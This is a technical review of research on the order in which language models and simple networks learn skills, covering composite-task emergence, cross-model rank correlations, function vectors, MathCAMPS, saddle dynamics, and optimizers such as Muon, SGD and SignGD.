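Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composites emerged no earlier than their components, 19 emerged before one component, and three emerged before both. It isn't clear what the 76 are, since the suite has only 38 composites. Because 76 is twice 38, the count may cover two models or two thresholds. The methods section describes a different count, over every combination of composite, component and model, which would give several hundred cases.

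A bigger problem is that a composite can count as emerging late even if the model never learns it. In their comparison of models, Liu and colleagues gave tasks that never passed the mark an emergence time just after the end of training, at 1,001 billion tokens for a run of 1,000 billion. If they did the same here, a composite that no model ever learns counts as emerging no earlier than its components, regardless of when or whether the models learned those components.

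There are probably many of these. A later analysis dropped tasks whose accuracy barely changed. According to a footnote, these were composites with reversal, which usually stayed at zero throughout. That analysis kept 26 of the 38 composites, and exactly 12 of the 38 ask the model to write a word backwards. If those 12 make up the same share of the 76, they account for 24 of the 54 successes. Without them, 30 of 52 composites, or 58%, emerged no earlier than their components.

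That is still better than chance. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time. Here it came first in only 3 of 52 cases, or 6%. The comparison is less exact because a composite that passes at the same checkpoint as its components also counts as a success, and widely spaced checkpoints probably produce many such ties.

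Exact-match scoring also accounts for part of this order. A model that writes "runing" for "running" will probably write "RUNING" for "RUNNING", so it is marked wrong on both tasks, and the composite adds a second step that it can get wrong. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes both components and fails the composite. The composite would then emerge later even if the model had been improving on all three tasks from the start.

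The scoring has less of this effect when the answer is a single letter. A model can give the first letter of the Spanish for "hello" without knowing how to spell "hola", and copying the first letter of the English word would also work. The exceptions should therefore cluster in tasks like this, and all three composites that emerged before both of their components involve taking the first letter.

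Those three inversions may have a second explanation. In the example Liu and colleagues give for the simple first-letter task, the input is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is "t", while the composites use single words. If that example is typical, the simple task is different from the first-letter step inside the composites and may be harder, so the inversions don't show that a model can learn a whole before its parts.

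The same mismatch can also produce results that seem to support the hypothesis. The simple task for capitals has 26 items, and its example turns "b" into "B", so it seems to cover just the letters of the alphabet. To answer "RUNNING", a model has to capitalise a whole word, which none of the simple tasks on the list tests. A model might turn "b" into "B" and "run" into "running" long before it can produce "RUNNING", only because capitalising a word is harder than capitalising a letter. A task that turns "running" into "RUNNING" would separate that difficulty from the difficulty of combining two steps. It would be easy to add, since the checkpoints are public.

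None of this shows whether the model works out "running" before "RUNNING". Khandelwal and Pavlick, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that language models sometimes work out the intermediate answer first and sometimes go directly to the final one. In the task that reverses a word and then takes the first letter, a model can skip the reversal and give the last letter of the original word. Models are bad at reversing words, so this may be how they manage the task.

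### How far the models agree

Across the 45 pairs of models, the mean rank correlation between emergence orders was 0.81. The lowest was 0.64, between the smallest Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, and the highest was 0.93. Amber, which was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, which was trained on much more code, had a correlation of 0.87.

Model size seems to matter more than model family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, an earlier-generation model from another developer, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

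Part of this agreement must come from tasks that neither model learned. All the tasks that a model never learns share last place in its ranking, so two models that fail on the same tasks will have similar rankings even if they learned the rest in unrelated orders. If two models fail on the same 30 of 100 tasks and learn the other 70 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.65. With 50 shared failures, it is 0.86.

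In such a case, the correlation shows that the same tasks are too hard for both models, which has no bearing on the order in which they learn the rest. This could also explain why the correlation is so high between models of similar size, since they probably fail on similar tasks. Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation for just the tasks that both models learned, which would show how much of the 0.81 is due to shared failures.

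They do give results for other definitions of emergence, in the comparison with 36 pairs:

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best on that task | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best on that task | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

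The first two rows use absolute thresholds and the last two use relative ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order is consistent only under absolute thresholds. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early while still doing the task badly, whereas an absolute threshold marks the point where the model can do the task. This explanation is plausible, and Evanson and colleagues suspected the same problem in their own measure.

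Shared failures could also explain the drop. Nearly every task reaches half of its own best score at some point, so a relative threshold leaves almost no never-learned tasks to raise the correlation. Both effects probably contribute, but the published numbers aren't enough to separate them.

The models share an order under relative thresholds as well as absolute ones, but it is much looser. With the threshold at half of each model's best score, 34 of the 36 correlations are still significantly positive, and at 80% of its best, 33 are. The exceptions all pair one of the two smaller Pythia models with a large OLMo model. For comparison, the 48 GPT-2 copies agreed at 0.743 under a relative threshold of 90%, on a different set of tests.

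Some of the tasks are very short. One has five items, two have ten, and three true-or-false logic tasks have 12 each. A model that guesses on 12 such items gets at least ten right about 2% of the time. If its guesses were independent between checkpoints, it would pass the 80% mark at least once in 20 checkpoints about a third of the time. The true rate is probably lower, because real models don't guess afresh at each checkpoint. The second row of the table is also reassuring. It requires three passes in a row, which removes most lucky results, and the mean correlation stays close to 0.8. The composites have at least 165 items each, so this is less of a problem for them, though some of their components have only 20 or 26.

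It is also unclear why the correlations in the threshold comparison cover between 93 and 107 tasks per pair when the suite has only 91. Some plots have labels such as "fact_extraction" and "logical_ops" next to the separate tasks in those groups. If these are group totals, the same items are counted twice, which would make the correlations look slightly more certain than they are but shouldn't change their size much.

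### Checkpoints too far apart to show onsets

Liu and colleagues say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. For Pythia, which trained on 300 billion tokens, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 15 billion apart.

Even the smallest of these gaps is about ten times as long as the whole training run of Evanson and colleagues' GPT-2 models, which were improving on nearly every test almost from the start. If the larger models also start to improve on everything that early, they do so long before the first useful checkpoint. By then, accuracy on an easy task may already be near its final level, and accuracy on a hard one may have been rising for billions of tokens.

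The scoring also hides when learning begins. A model scores zero if its probability for "RUNNING" has started to rise but is still lower than its probability for "running". A composite score that stays flat for several checkpoints and then rises is therefore compatible with both sequential and parallel learning. Pythia has public checkpoints from the first few hundred steps, which Belrose and colleagues used. Measuring the probability of the correct answer at those checkpoints, for both the composites and their components, could show which starts to rise first.

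### Predicting a learning curve from other tasks

The third part of the hypothesis links learning curves to function vectors. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task inside a model. Eric Todd and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, found that adding such a vector to a model's activity can make it perform the task without any examples.

To get a function vector for a task such as forming plurals, Liu and colleagues gave each model prompts with worked examples ("child → children") followed by a new word. They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly, recorded its internal activity at the last position before the answer, and averaged the recordings. For one model, they used only the output of a few attention heads with a strong causal effect on the task. For the other eight, they used the entire activity of one layer, which is a looser notion of a function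 vector because that activity also reflects things like the prompt's format and the kind of words in it.

They then held out one composite at a time and tried to reconstruct its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks. The similarity between two tasks with vectors vᵢ and vⱼ is

K(vᵢ, vⱼ) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. The predicted accuracy of the held-out task c at training step t is

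â(t) = kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y(t).

Here k contains the similarities between c and each of the other tasks, K contains the similarities among those tasks, and y(t) contains their accuracies at step t. The inverse matrix prevents two near-identical tasks from being counted twice, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

In the simplest case, with two other tasks that have nothing in common and λ close to zero, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of their accuracies. If the held-out task has a similarity of 0.7 to the first and 0.2 to the second, and their accuracies at some checkpoint are 0.9 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.73. At an earlier checkpoint, with accuracies of 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.30. The weights are the same at every checkpoint, so the predicted curve is a weighted sum of the other two curves.

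When predictions could use all the other tasks, the mean R² (the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves) ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models. The mean absolute error (the average gap between the curves) ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the best predictions was for translating French into English capitals in OLMo-2 7B, with an R² of 0.99 and an error of 0.017. For English into French capitals, R² was only 0.51.

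These numbers are less impressive than they look. Most learning curves rise, and two rising curves correlate even if they rise at different times. A curve that jumps from 0 to 1 after the fifth of 20 checkpoints has an R² of 0.5 with one that jumps after the eighth. Liu and colleagues don't report a baseline. The natural one would be the average curve of the other composites, with no function vectors. Some of the held-out tasks also closely resemble tasks that aren't held out. When translating French into English capitals is held out, the model's results on translating Spanish into English capitals are still used to fit the prediction.

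The method can fill in a curve that nobody measured during training, but it can't forecast one. It predicts the held-out task at step t from the accuracies of the other tasks at the same step. It also needs a version of the model that can already do the held-out task, because it discards every prompt that the model gets wrong. These requirements limit its use for live monitoring.

A second version of the test used only the simple tasks to predict the composites. The mean absolute error rose for every model, on average from about 0.105 to 0.240. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a composition bottleneck, meaning that composites share something that their components lack.

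R² hardly changed, though. Its average over the nine models fell from 0.75 to 0.69, and for two models it rose. R² doesn't depend on the height of a curve, so a prediction that is half the true accuracy at every checkpoint has an R² of 1. The simple tasks therefore predict the shape of a composite's curve nearly as well as all the tasks together do, but they get its level wrong. This is roughly what we would expect if composites improve alongside simple tasks but have more ways to fail. If composites had stayed flat until their components had stopped improving, their curves would have been harder to predict from the components' curves, so this result, if anything, counts slightly against strictly sequential learning. It is only weak evidence, because the test excluded the 12 composites that were hardest for the models.

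### The order of school mathematics

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) contains problems for 44 kindergarten to eighth-grade standards from the Common Core, the curriculum that most American states use. It splits some of these standards, for a total of 49 skills and 4,900 problems. The 44 standards are about a fifth of the curriculum for those grades and leave out anything that requires an explanation or a drawing.

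A program first generates each problem as a formula, which fixes the correct answer, and GPT-4 then turns it into a short story. The story doesn't always match the formula. Given the product 79.24 × 37.6, GPT-4 wrote about a treasure chest with 37.6 kilograms of coins weighing 79.24 grams each, and asked for the number of coins, which requires division. To catch such cases, the researchers had GPT-4 translate the story back into a formula without seeing the original, and discarded the problem if the answer had changed. They checked a sample of 245 problems by hand and found 30 mismatched stories, 25 of which this test caught.

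They ran the problems on checkpoints of Amber, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 12B, three of the models that Liu and colleagues later used. In the post *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes how a subset of its model's checkpoints was tested without further training, with two worked examples in each prompt to show the answer format. According to the post, the model learned simple arithmetic first and algebra later, although the training data was not in that order.

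Mishra and colleagues say that the order in which the models learned skills measurably correlates with the school curriculum, but they don't give a coefficient, so the strength of the match is unclear. There were also clear exceptions. The models learned to evaluate exponents, a sixth-grade skill, early, but were slow to learn fractions, some of which children learn in fourth grade. Among the seventh-grade skills, all three models learned operations with decimals sooner and faster than those with fractions.

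The researchers suggest that decimals are easy because 0.28 + 0.45 looks much like 28 + 45. To add 7/3 and 2/5, a model first has to find a common denominator. Multiplying fractions takes fewer steps than adding them, and some of the models learned it relatively quickly, which fits the idea that models learn tasks with more steps later. But the researchers also mention that the way models split numbers into tokens could favour decimals, and so could web text if decimals are more common in it.

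Among second-grade skills, the models did better at adding up to four two-digit numbers than at solving word problems with one or two steps, even though the word problems had easier sums. The number of steps did not predict difficulty here, apparently because the wording made the word problems harder. A curriculum orders skills by their mathematics, so its order may not match their difficulty for a language model.

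School grade only partly predicts how difficult a problem is, even for fully trained models. Across more than 20 language models from 2024 and earlier, average accuracy was around 90% on material up to third grade, 70% in fourth grade and below 60% in fifth, but it rose again to nearly 80% in sixth. Skills on which a model ends up more accurate will usually reach any fixed accuracy threshold earlier in training. So the order in which models learn skills may match the curriculum largely because early-grade problems are easier, and the match doesn't require models to use what they learned from one grade in the next.

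OLMo's developers trained it in two stages, first on 3.9 trillion tokens of broad web text and then on a smaller collection with a lot of high-quality mathematics and science. Any skill that the model picked up in the second stage would appear late because the relevant data came late. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because they studied only the first trillion tokens of the same model's training.

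Mishra and colleagues also asked follow-up questions, which come closer to a composite task. After a correct answer, the model had to redo the problem with one number changed or do a further step with the result, such as adding another fraction to it. They plotted how often the models solved a problem and how often they solved it together with its follow-ups. Both scores rose during training, and the second began rising before the first leveled off. The curves for single skills were smooth as well. The gap between the two scores tended to widen, which the researchers attribute to models solving harder problems as training goes on, since harder problems tend to have harder follow-ups.

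## Why gradient training sometimes learns one thing at a time

Researchers can calculate exactly when a skill should appear in some very simple networks, but open language models are too complicated for this. The best-known simple case is the two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then by a second. It can improve on several unrelated patterns from the first moment of training and still look as if it learned them one after another. How sequential the learning looks depends on the size of the starting weights, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and, for at least one optimizer, the batch size.

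### Two patterns of different strength

Suppose the network receives two uncorrelated signals of equal variance and must learn to multiply the first by 4 and the second by 1. These two input-output patterns are called modes, and their strengths are 4 and 1. When the data is less tidy, researchers find the modes by singular value decomposition, which splits the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns and gives the strength of each.

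The network handles each mode with one weight in each layer, a and b, so the strength it has learned so far is the product θ = ab. If the correct strength is λ, the mode adds ½(λ − ab)² to the loss. Gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

da/dt = b(λ − ab) and db/dt = a(λ − ab).

Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product then grows at the rate 2θ(λ − θ). A change in the unit of time removes the 2:

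dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published this result in 2014. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate it with its solution for a starting strength θ₀:

θ(t) = λ / [1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt)].

The equation assumes that the layers are already aligned with the modes. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that this assumption is reasonable. From small random weights, gradient descent aligns the layers early, while the loss is still almost flat.

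The factor θ makes the beginning slow. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither can move much. During this period θ grows roughly as e^(λt), which means that the strong mode's exponent is four times as large. With a start of 0.001 for both modes, the percentages of the correct strength are:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
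| Strong mode (λ = 4) | 0.03 | 1.3 | 43 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak mode (λ = 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 13 | 29 | 52 | 75 |

The strong mode reaches half strength at t = 2.07 and the weak mode at t = 6.91. At t = 2.07, the weak mode is still at 0.8% of its full strength, but that is eight times its starting value.

This is parallel learning by the definition Evanson and colleagues use, because both modes improve from the start. The modes also don't interfere with each other, which meets the condition under which Schulz and colleagues expect all losses to fall together. But a researcher whose test can't detect anything below 5% would first notice the weak mode at t = 3.96, when the strong one is more than 99.9% complete, so the measured onsets would look sequential.

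The delay comes from having two layers. With a single layer, θ grows at rate λ − θ, and from a start near zero both modes reach half strength at about t = 0.69, whatever their strengths. The delay also depends on the starting value. If θ₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the weak mode is already at 22% when the strong one reaches half strength, and if θ₀ is 0.000001, it is below 0.005%. A smaller start postpones the weak mode's rise but doesn't slow it. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 units of time in each case, so after a long enough wait it looks like a sudden jump.

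The network in this example learns the strong mode first because it accounts for more of the error, not because it is a component of the weak one. The n-gram phases could have a similar cause if word frequencies are the strongest pattern in text, though a transformer's loss on English doesn't split into modes this neatly. The evidence is better for word2vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers. According to Rhee and colleagues, a model made of two multiplied matrices correctly predicts how word2vec learns.

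### From one saddle to the next

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit simpler patterns before more complex ones. In a linear network, a simpler function uses fewer modes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the idea to other networks, counting a function as simple if the architecture could compute it with few units. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

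Their explanation relies on saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. For example, if a network has to learn a strength of 1 as the product of two weights, a and b, its loss is ½(1 − ab)². At a = b = 0, both gradients are zero, although the loss is far from its minimum. Raising both weights from there lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Training that starts near a saddle moves away slowly because the gradient there is small.

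The points where training stops in a narrow network also exist in wider ones. Suppose a network with a single hidden neuron has learned all it can, so its gradients are zero. If the neuron is replaced with two copies that have the same input weights, and one copy gets 30% of the output weight and the other 70%, the output is unchanged and the gradients are still zero. The wider network can stall there even though it could do better.

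Zhang and colleagues also prove that two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A network with 100 neurons can therefore behave for a long time as if it had one. In each round of learning, the network leaves a saddle, behaves like a network with one more effective unit, and approaches the next saddle, which makes its loss curve look like a staircase. The added unit is a mode in linear networks and a head in self-attention models.

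The proofs about saddles and identical neurons cover a wide range of architectures. The claim that training follows this route is less secure, because Zhang and colleagues support it with heuristic arguments, which they work out in detail for two-layer networks of particular kinds. They also note that the same architectures can learn smoothly when initialized differently.

They find two separate reasons for the stages. In linear networks the reason is the data. Let the starting weights have a typical size ε, and let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of the two strongest modes. By the time the weights for the first mode have grown to about 1, those for the second have a size of about

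ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

For ε = 0.01 and strengths of 4 and 1, this is 0.03. For strengths of 4 and 3.6, it is 0.63, so the network learns the two modes almost together. This might partly explain why the losses fell together in Schulz and colleagues' main experiment, where the three parts were equally common. However, frequency is only one influence on strength, and their networks were not linear.

In linear self-attention (attention without its usual normalising step), heads learn one at a time because of their random starting weights. Each head multiplies three kinds of weights, and if all three have size u, then u grows at a rate proportional to u². If the rate is exactly u², a head that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at t = 49, when a head that starts at 0.01 has reached only about 0.02. Under the exponential growth of the two-layer network, the second head would already be at 0.5. A small lead at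 the start can therefore determine which head learns first, even if nothing in the data favours that head.

Deeper networks are harder to analyse. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) examines how networks with the common ReLU activation leave the first saddle. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which means at least twice as large at layer 16. One pattern therefore starts out stronger than the others in the deep layers, though this result covers only the first step of the staircase.

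### Muon reverses the order

All of this assumes gradient descent. Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, treats weak and strong modes more equally. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that it has become one of the new default choices and that DeepSeek-V4 was trained with it.

Muon splits the gradient for each weight matrix into its singular directions and sets all the nonzero strengths to approximately 1. A direction with a large gradient then moves no faster than one with a small gradient. In the two-mode network, a and b grow at a constant speed until their product is correct:

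dθ/dt = √θ × sign(λ − θ),

where the sign is +1 below the correct strength and −1 above it. This is the full-batch version, in which every step uses all the data, and it leaves out momentum (a running average of past gradients).

With Muon, both modes start at 0.001 and have exactly the same strength until t = 1.94. At that point the weak mode is complete, but the strong mode has reached only 1 of its final strength of 4, and it finishes at t = 3.94. Rhee and colleagues derive this order, with the weak mode finishing first, for matrix factorisation in general, and Dragutinović and colleagues derive it for two-layer linear networks, building on earlier work. Muon also avoids the long wait at the first saddle, because its steps don't shrink when the gradient does.

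Dragutinović and colleagues argue that Muon loses a useful simplicity bias in exchange for this speed. In one experiment, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position revealed the correct digit. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random batch, relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than a network trained with Muon, which learned to use both clues earlier. When the added pixel was faint, the SGD network did better on images without it. As the pixel became brighter, it became the dominant clue for the SGD network, and the Muon network did better.

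Another experiment tested whether a network finds a rule that several tasks share. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and the network had to send the numbers to seven output channels. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-channel combinations. The network trained with SGD also handled the other 35 correctly. The one trained with a simplified Muon fitted the 14 equally well but did badly on the rest.

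They found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer trained to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. The training data included forward steps of 1, 2 and 3 and backward steps of 1 and 3, but no backward steps of 2. The model trained with SGD handled backward steps of 2 nearly as well as forward steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on the backward steps of 2.

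These results fit the idea that learning one thing at a time helps a network find shared structure. But the order of learning may not be the cause, because the two optimizers also differ in other ways. The networks and tasks were also very small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens at larger scale.

### Noise from small batches

Jacobs and Burkholz argue that Muon works so well on real models, despite removing a helpful bias, because real training uses batches, and the random error in each batch's gradient can bring the bias back.

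Consider the first steps of the two-mode example, where the remaining errors are about 4 and 1. Without noise, Muon sees two positive numbers and moves both modes at full speed. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The first number comes out positive 65.5% of the time and the second 54.0%, so the average signs are 0.31 and 0.08. The strong mode again receives a push almost four times as large. For large noise, and with a suitable unit of time, the average behavior follows

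dθ/dt = √θ × (λ − θ).

The three rules give these results from a starting value of 0.001. The units of time differ between rows, so times can only be compared within a row.

| Training rule | Strong mode at half strength | Weak mode at half strength | Weak mode's progress when the strong one is at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.07 | 6.91 | 0.8% |
| Full-batch Muon | 2.77 | 1.35 | 100% |
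| Muon with large noise | 0.87 | 1.70 | 19% |

Noise therefore restores the order in this equation but not the long delay, as Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge. Their simulations with real batches came closer to a true sequence. On a 10 × 10 matrix with five nonzero modes, the modes appeared one after another when each batch held a single example. They suspect that the equation misses this because it spreads the noise evenly over all directions, unlike real batches. In their theory, extra layers also lengthen the delay.

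Training in batches doesn't guarantee the effect, since Dragutinović and colleagues also used batches in the digit and source-and-channel experiments. The noise has to be large compared with the gradient, so the result may depend on the task as well as the batch size.

Evidence from language models comes from Jacobs and Burkholz, who trained a Llama-type transformer with 162 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens of educational web text. They varied the batch size and measured the effective rank of the final weight matrices, which is a count of singular values in which small ones count for less. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

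| Sequences per batch | Total effective rank, same learning rate | Total effective rank, learning rate scaled with batch | Accuracy (%), same learning rate | Accuracy (%), learning rate scaled with batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79 | 40.79 |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48 | 40.71 |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18 | 40.78 |

The rank rises with batch size, as predicted, and by more than it varies between runs. But it rises by only 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and 0.3% with a scaled one. Even the smallest batch contained about 131,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover small batches. In an image model, the effective rank of the product that controls attention rose by about 42%, over a much wider range of batch sizes.

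More importantly, effective rank at the end of training doesn't directly measure the order of learning. In the two-mode example, all three rules finish with the same strengths, 4 and 1. The language-model experiment shows that smaller batches left slightly simpler weights, but it would take tests at checkpoints during training to find out whether the model learned its skills in sequence.

### Dominoes without dependence

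Language models have mostly been trained with Adam and its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter separately. This can make unrelated skills compete. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, used Adam to train a two-layer network on two independent parity tasks, the first of which counted ten times as much in training as the second. In a parity task, the network has to say whether the number of 1s at a few hidden positions in a string is odd. The network made rapid progress on the second task only after it had finished learning the first, which they call the domino effect. The delay was still much shorter than the tenfold difference would suggest.

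They explain it with a simpler optimizer, SignGD, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 0.9 from the common task and −0.1 from the rare one. The sum is positive, so the step is the same as it would be without the rare task. If this happens for most parameters, the model makes little progress on the rare task until the common task's gradient has almost disappeared. Under SGD, each task's gradient affects the step in proportion to its size.

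Like SignGD, Muon discards the size of the gradient, but it has the opposite effect in the two-mode network. The difference seems to depend on where the skills are represented. Muon takes a fixed-size step in each singular direction, so modes in separate directions don't compete. SignGD uses the sign of each parameter's gradient, so two skills that use the same parameters compete to determine each sign.

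Ziming Liu and colleagues turn this competition into an equation. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned and pᵢ the skill's frequency. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for effort that goes to no skill. If N₀ is zero, the total progress per unit of time is constant and the skills divide it among themselves. The equation also implies u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁), so the frequencies alone determine how far one skill has come when another reaches a given level.

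With a tenfold difference in frequency, the rare skill is 7% learned when the common one is half learned, and 37% learned when the common one is 99% learned, so the two are learned partly at the same time. With a hundredfold difference, the rare skill is only 4.5% learned when the common one reaches 99%. In simulations too, the pattern is clearest when frequencies are very unequal, and many skills with less extreme differences have smoother curves.

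Ziming Liu and colleagues report that dependence between tasks can also produce the domino effect. An experiment on dependent parities therefore has to compare them with unrelated tasks of the same frequency and difficulty. Otherwise, a delay caused by tasks competing during optimization could be mistaken for evidence that one task must be learned before another.

### When an easy part helps with a hard one

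In some cases, simple parts should speed up the learning of complex ones. Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, use a quantity called the leap to measure how hierarchical a target function is. The leap is roughly the largest number of new input variables that a network has to discover at once.

Let each input be +1 or −1. The function x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because no smaller set of these inputs gives any hint of the answer. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1. A network can find x₁ from the first term, use it to find x₂, and then find x₃. Their conjecture is that training time grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

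d^max(leap, 2),

where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and equal constants, the first function would take about a million units of time and the second about 10,000. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and some restrictions on training. In that setting, the networks find the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle.

The second function contains the easy terms, so learning them lowers the loss. In a composite task, learning only some of the parts may not lower the loss. For example, a network that has learned only one of the two parities in a combined parity can do no better than chance.

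### Skills as indivisible units

Michaud and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the quantization model, in 2023. It treats a network's knowledge as many small units, or quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. In this model, the network learns the most frequently useful quanta first. If the kth most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), then after the network has learned K quanta, the loss that further learning could remove is proportional to K^−α. With α = 1, learning ten times as many quanta cuts this loss to about a tenth.

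Minniti and colleagues add difficulty to the theory. In their version, the time to acquire a quantum q is

T ∝ κ/p,

where p is the share of examples that require it and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. Their example is a network that has to compute x⁸. Going there directly may be hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can do it three times.

This formula can reproduce the reversal they found, where a network learned composite tasks first once those were five times as common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple skill has κ = 1 and p = 0.1, so it takes 10 units of time to learn. The composite has κ = 4 on its own and κ = 1 once the network has learned the simple skill. If the composite is equally common, it takes 40 units to learn directly but only 10 more after the simple skill, so the network learns the simple skill first. If the composite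 has p = 0.5, it takes only 8 units to learn directly, so the network learns it first.

When difficulty was equal, frequency predicted much of the order. Among the 64 separate parity tasks, more frequent tasks tended to be learned sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. But the theory assumes that skills come in all-or-nothing units, and parity fits that assumption unusually well because partial knowledge of it is useless, whereas the modes in a linear network grow continuously.

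In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal predict instead that models should become competent at combinations of skills at essentially the same scale, and at the same rate, as they do at the single skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, and they use the known decline of loss with scale to work out how competence should improve.

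The result depends on what counts as a single skill. Arora and Goyal measure a skill by success on texts that involve it. Those texts involve other skills too, so the score already includes some ability to combine skills. In the quantization model, a network can have learned a quantum and still fail on every text that also needs one it hasn't learned. The quantization model also predicts that common quanta are learned first within a training run. Arora and Goyal's prediction is about how models improve with scale, so it doesn't directly give an order of learning within a run.

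The two theories' predictions differ most for rare combinations of skills. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, too many for any training text to include enough examples of each. If combining two particular skills is a separate quantum, the model never learns a pair that never occurs in training. If the model can learn a general way of combining skills, it should handle a new pair as soon as it has learned both skills. Dragutinović and colleagues found both outcomes in transformers trained on the same task. The one trained with SGD could take the backward steps of 2 that were absent from its training data, but the one trained with Muon could not.

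## Teaching the simple parts first

Schulz and colleagues trained tiny transformers on full strings from a grammar, and the models improved on all parts of the grammar together. When the researchers taught one part first, some very small models reached a lower final loss. Other groups have trained larger models on brackets or logic before English, or sorted ordinary text by difficulty. Several of these interventions sped up learning, but there is little sign that they changed the order in which the models learned.

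### A subgrammar before the full grammar

Schulz and colleagues compared two groups of 30 models with different random starting weights. One group trained only on the full grammar, while the other was pretrained on a subgrammar and then trained on the full grammar. Both groups trained for the same total number of epochs (passes through a training set) and on the same number of strings. For example, if a pretrained model spent 10 epochs on the subgrammar and 45 on the full grammar, its counterpart spent all 55 on the full grammar. Subgrammar strings are generally shorter, so the pretrained models probably also saw fewer tokens.

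Despite this handicap, the pretrained two-layer models tended to end with a lower KL divergence. The advantage disappeared in four-layer models, which reached a lower divergence than the two-layer ones with or without pretraining. Pretraining for too long also reduced the gain. An appendix describes the improvement as consistent, but the main text limits it to smaller models.

Schulz and colleagues tested whether a subgrammar's position in the string affects how well a model retains it, using a grammar whose strings always contain three parts in the same order. The models kept what they had learned whether the subgrammar came first, in the middle or last, although one might expect a transformer to retain an earlier part better because it reads from left to right. The result is perhaps unsurprising, because every full string contains all three parts, so the second phase still trains the model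 on the part it learned first.

### Measuring how alike two networks are

Pretraining also made models with different starting weights more alike inside. Comparing them neuron by neuron wouldn't reveal this, because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. Schulz and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Let H and H′ contain the activity of the two networks, with one row per token and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

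CKA = ‖HᵀH′‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ × ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

If each network has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activities. Suppose the first neuron's activity on four tokens is 1, 1, −1 and −1. A neuron with −2, −2, 2 and 2 has a CKA of 1 with it, because it separates the tokens the same way and CKA doesn't depend on sign or scale. A neuron with 1, 1, 1 and −1 separates only the last token from the others, and its CKA with the first neuron is 0.33.

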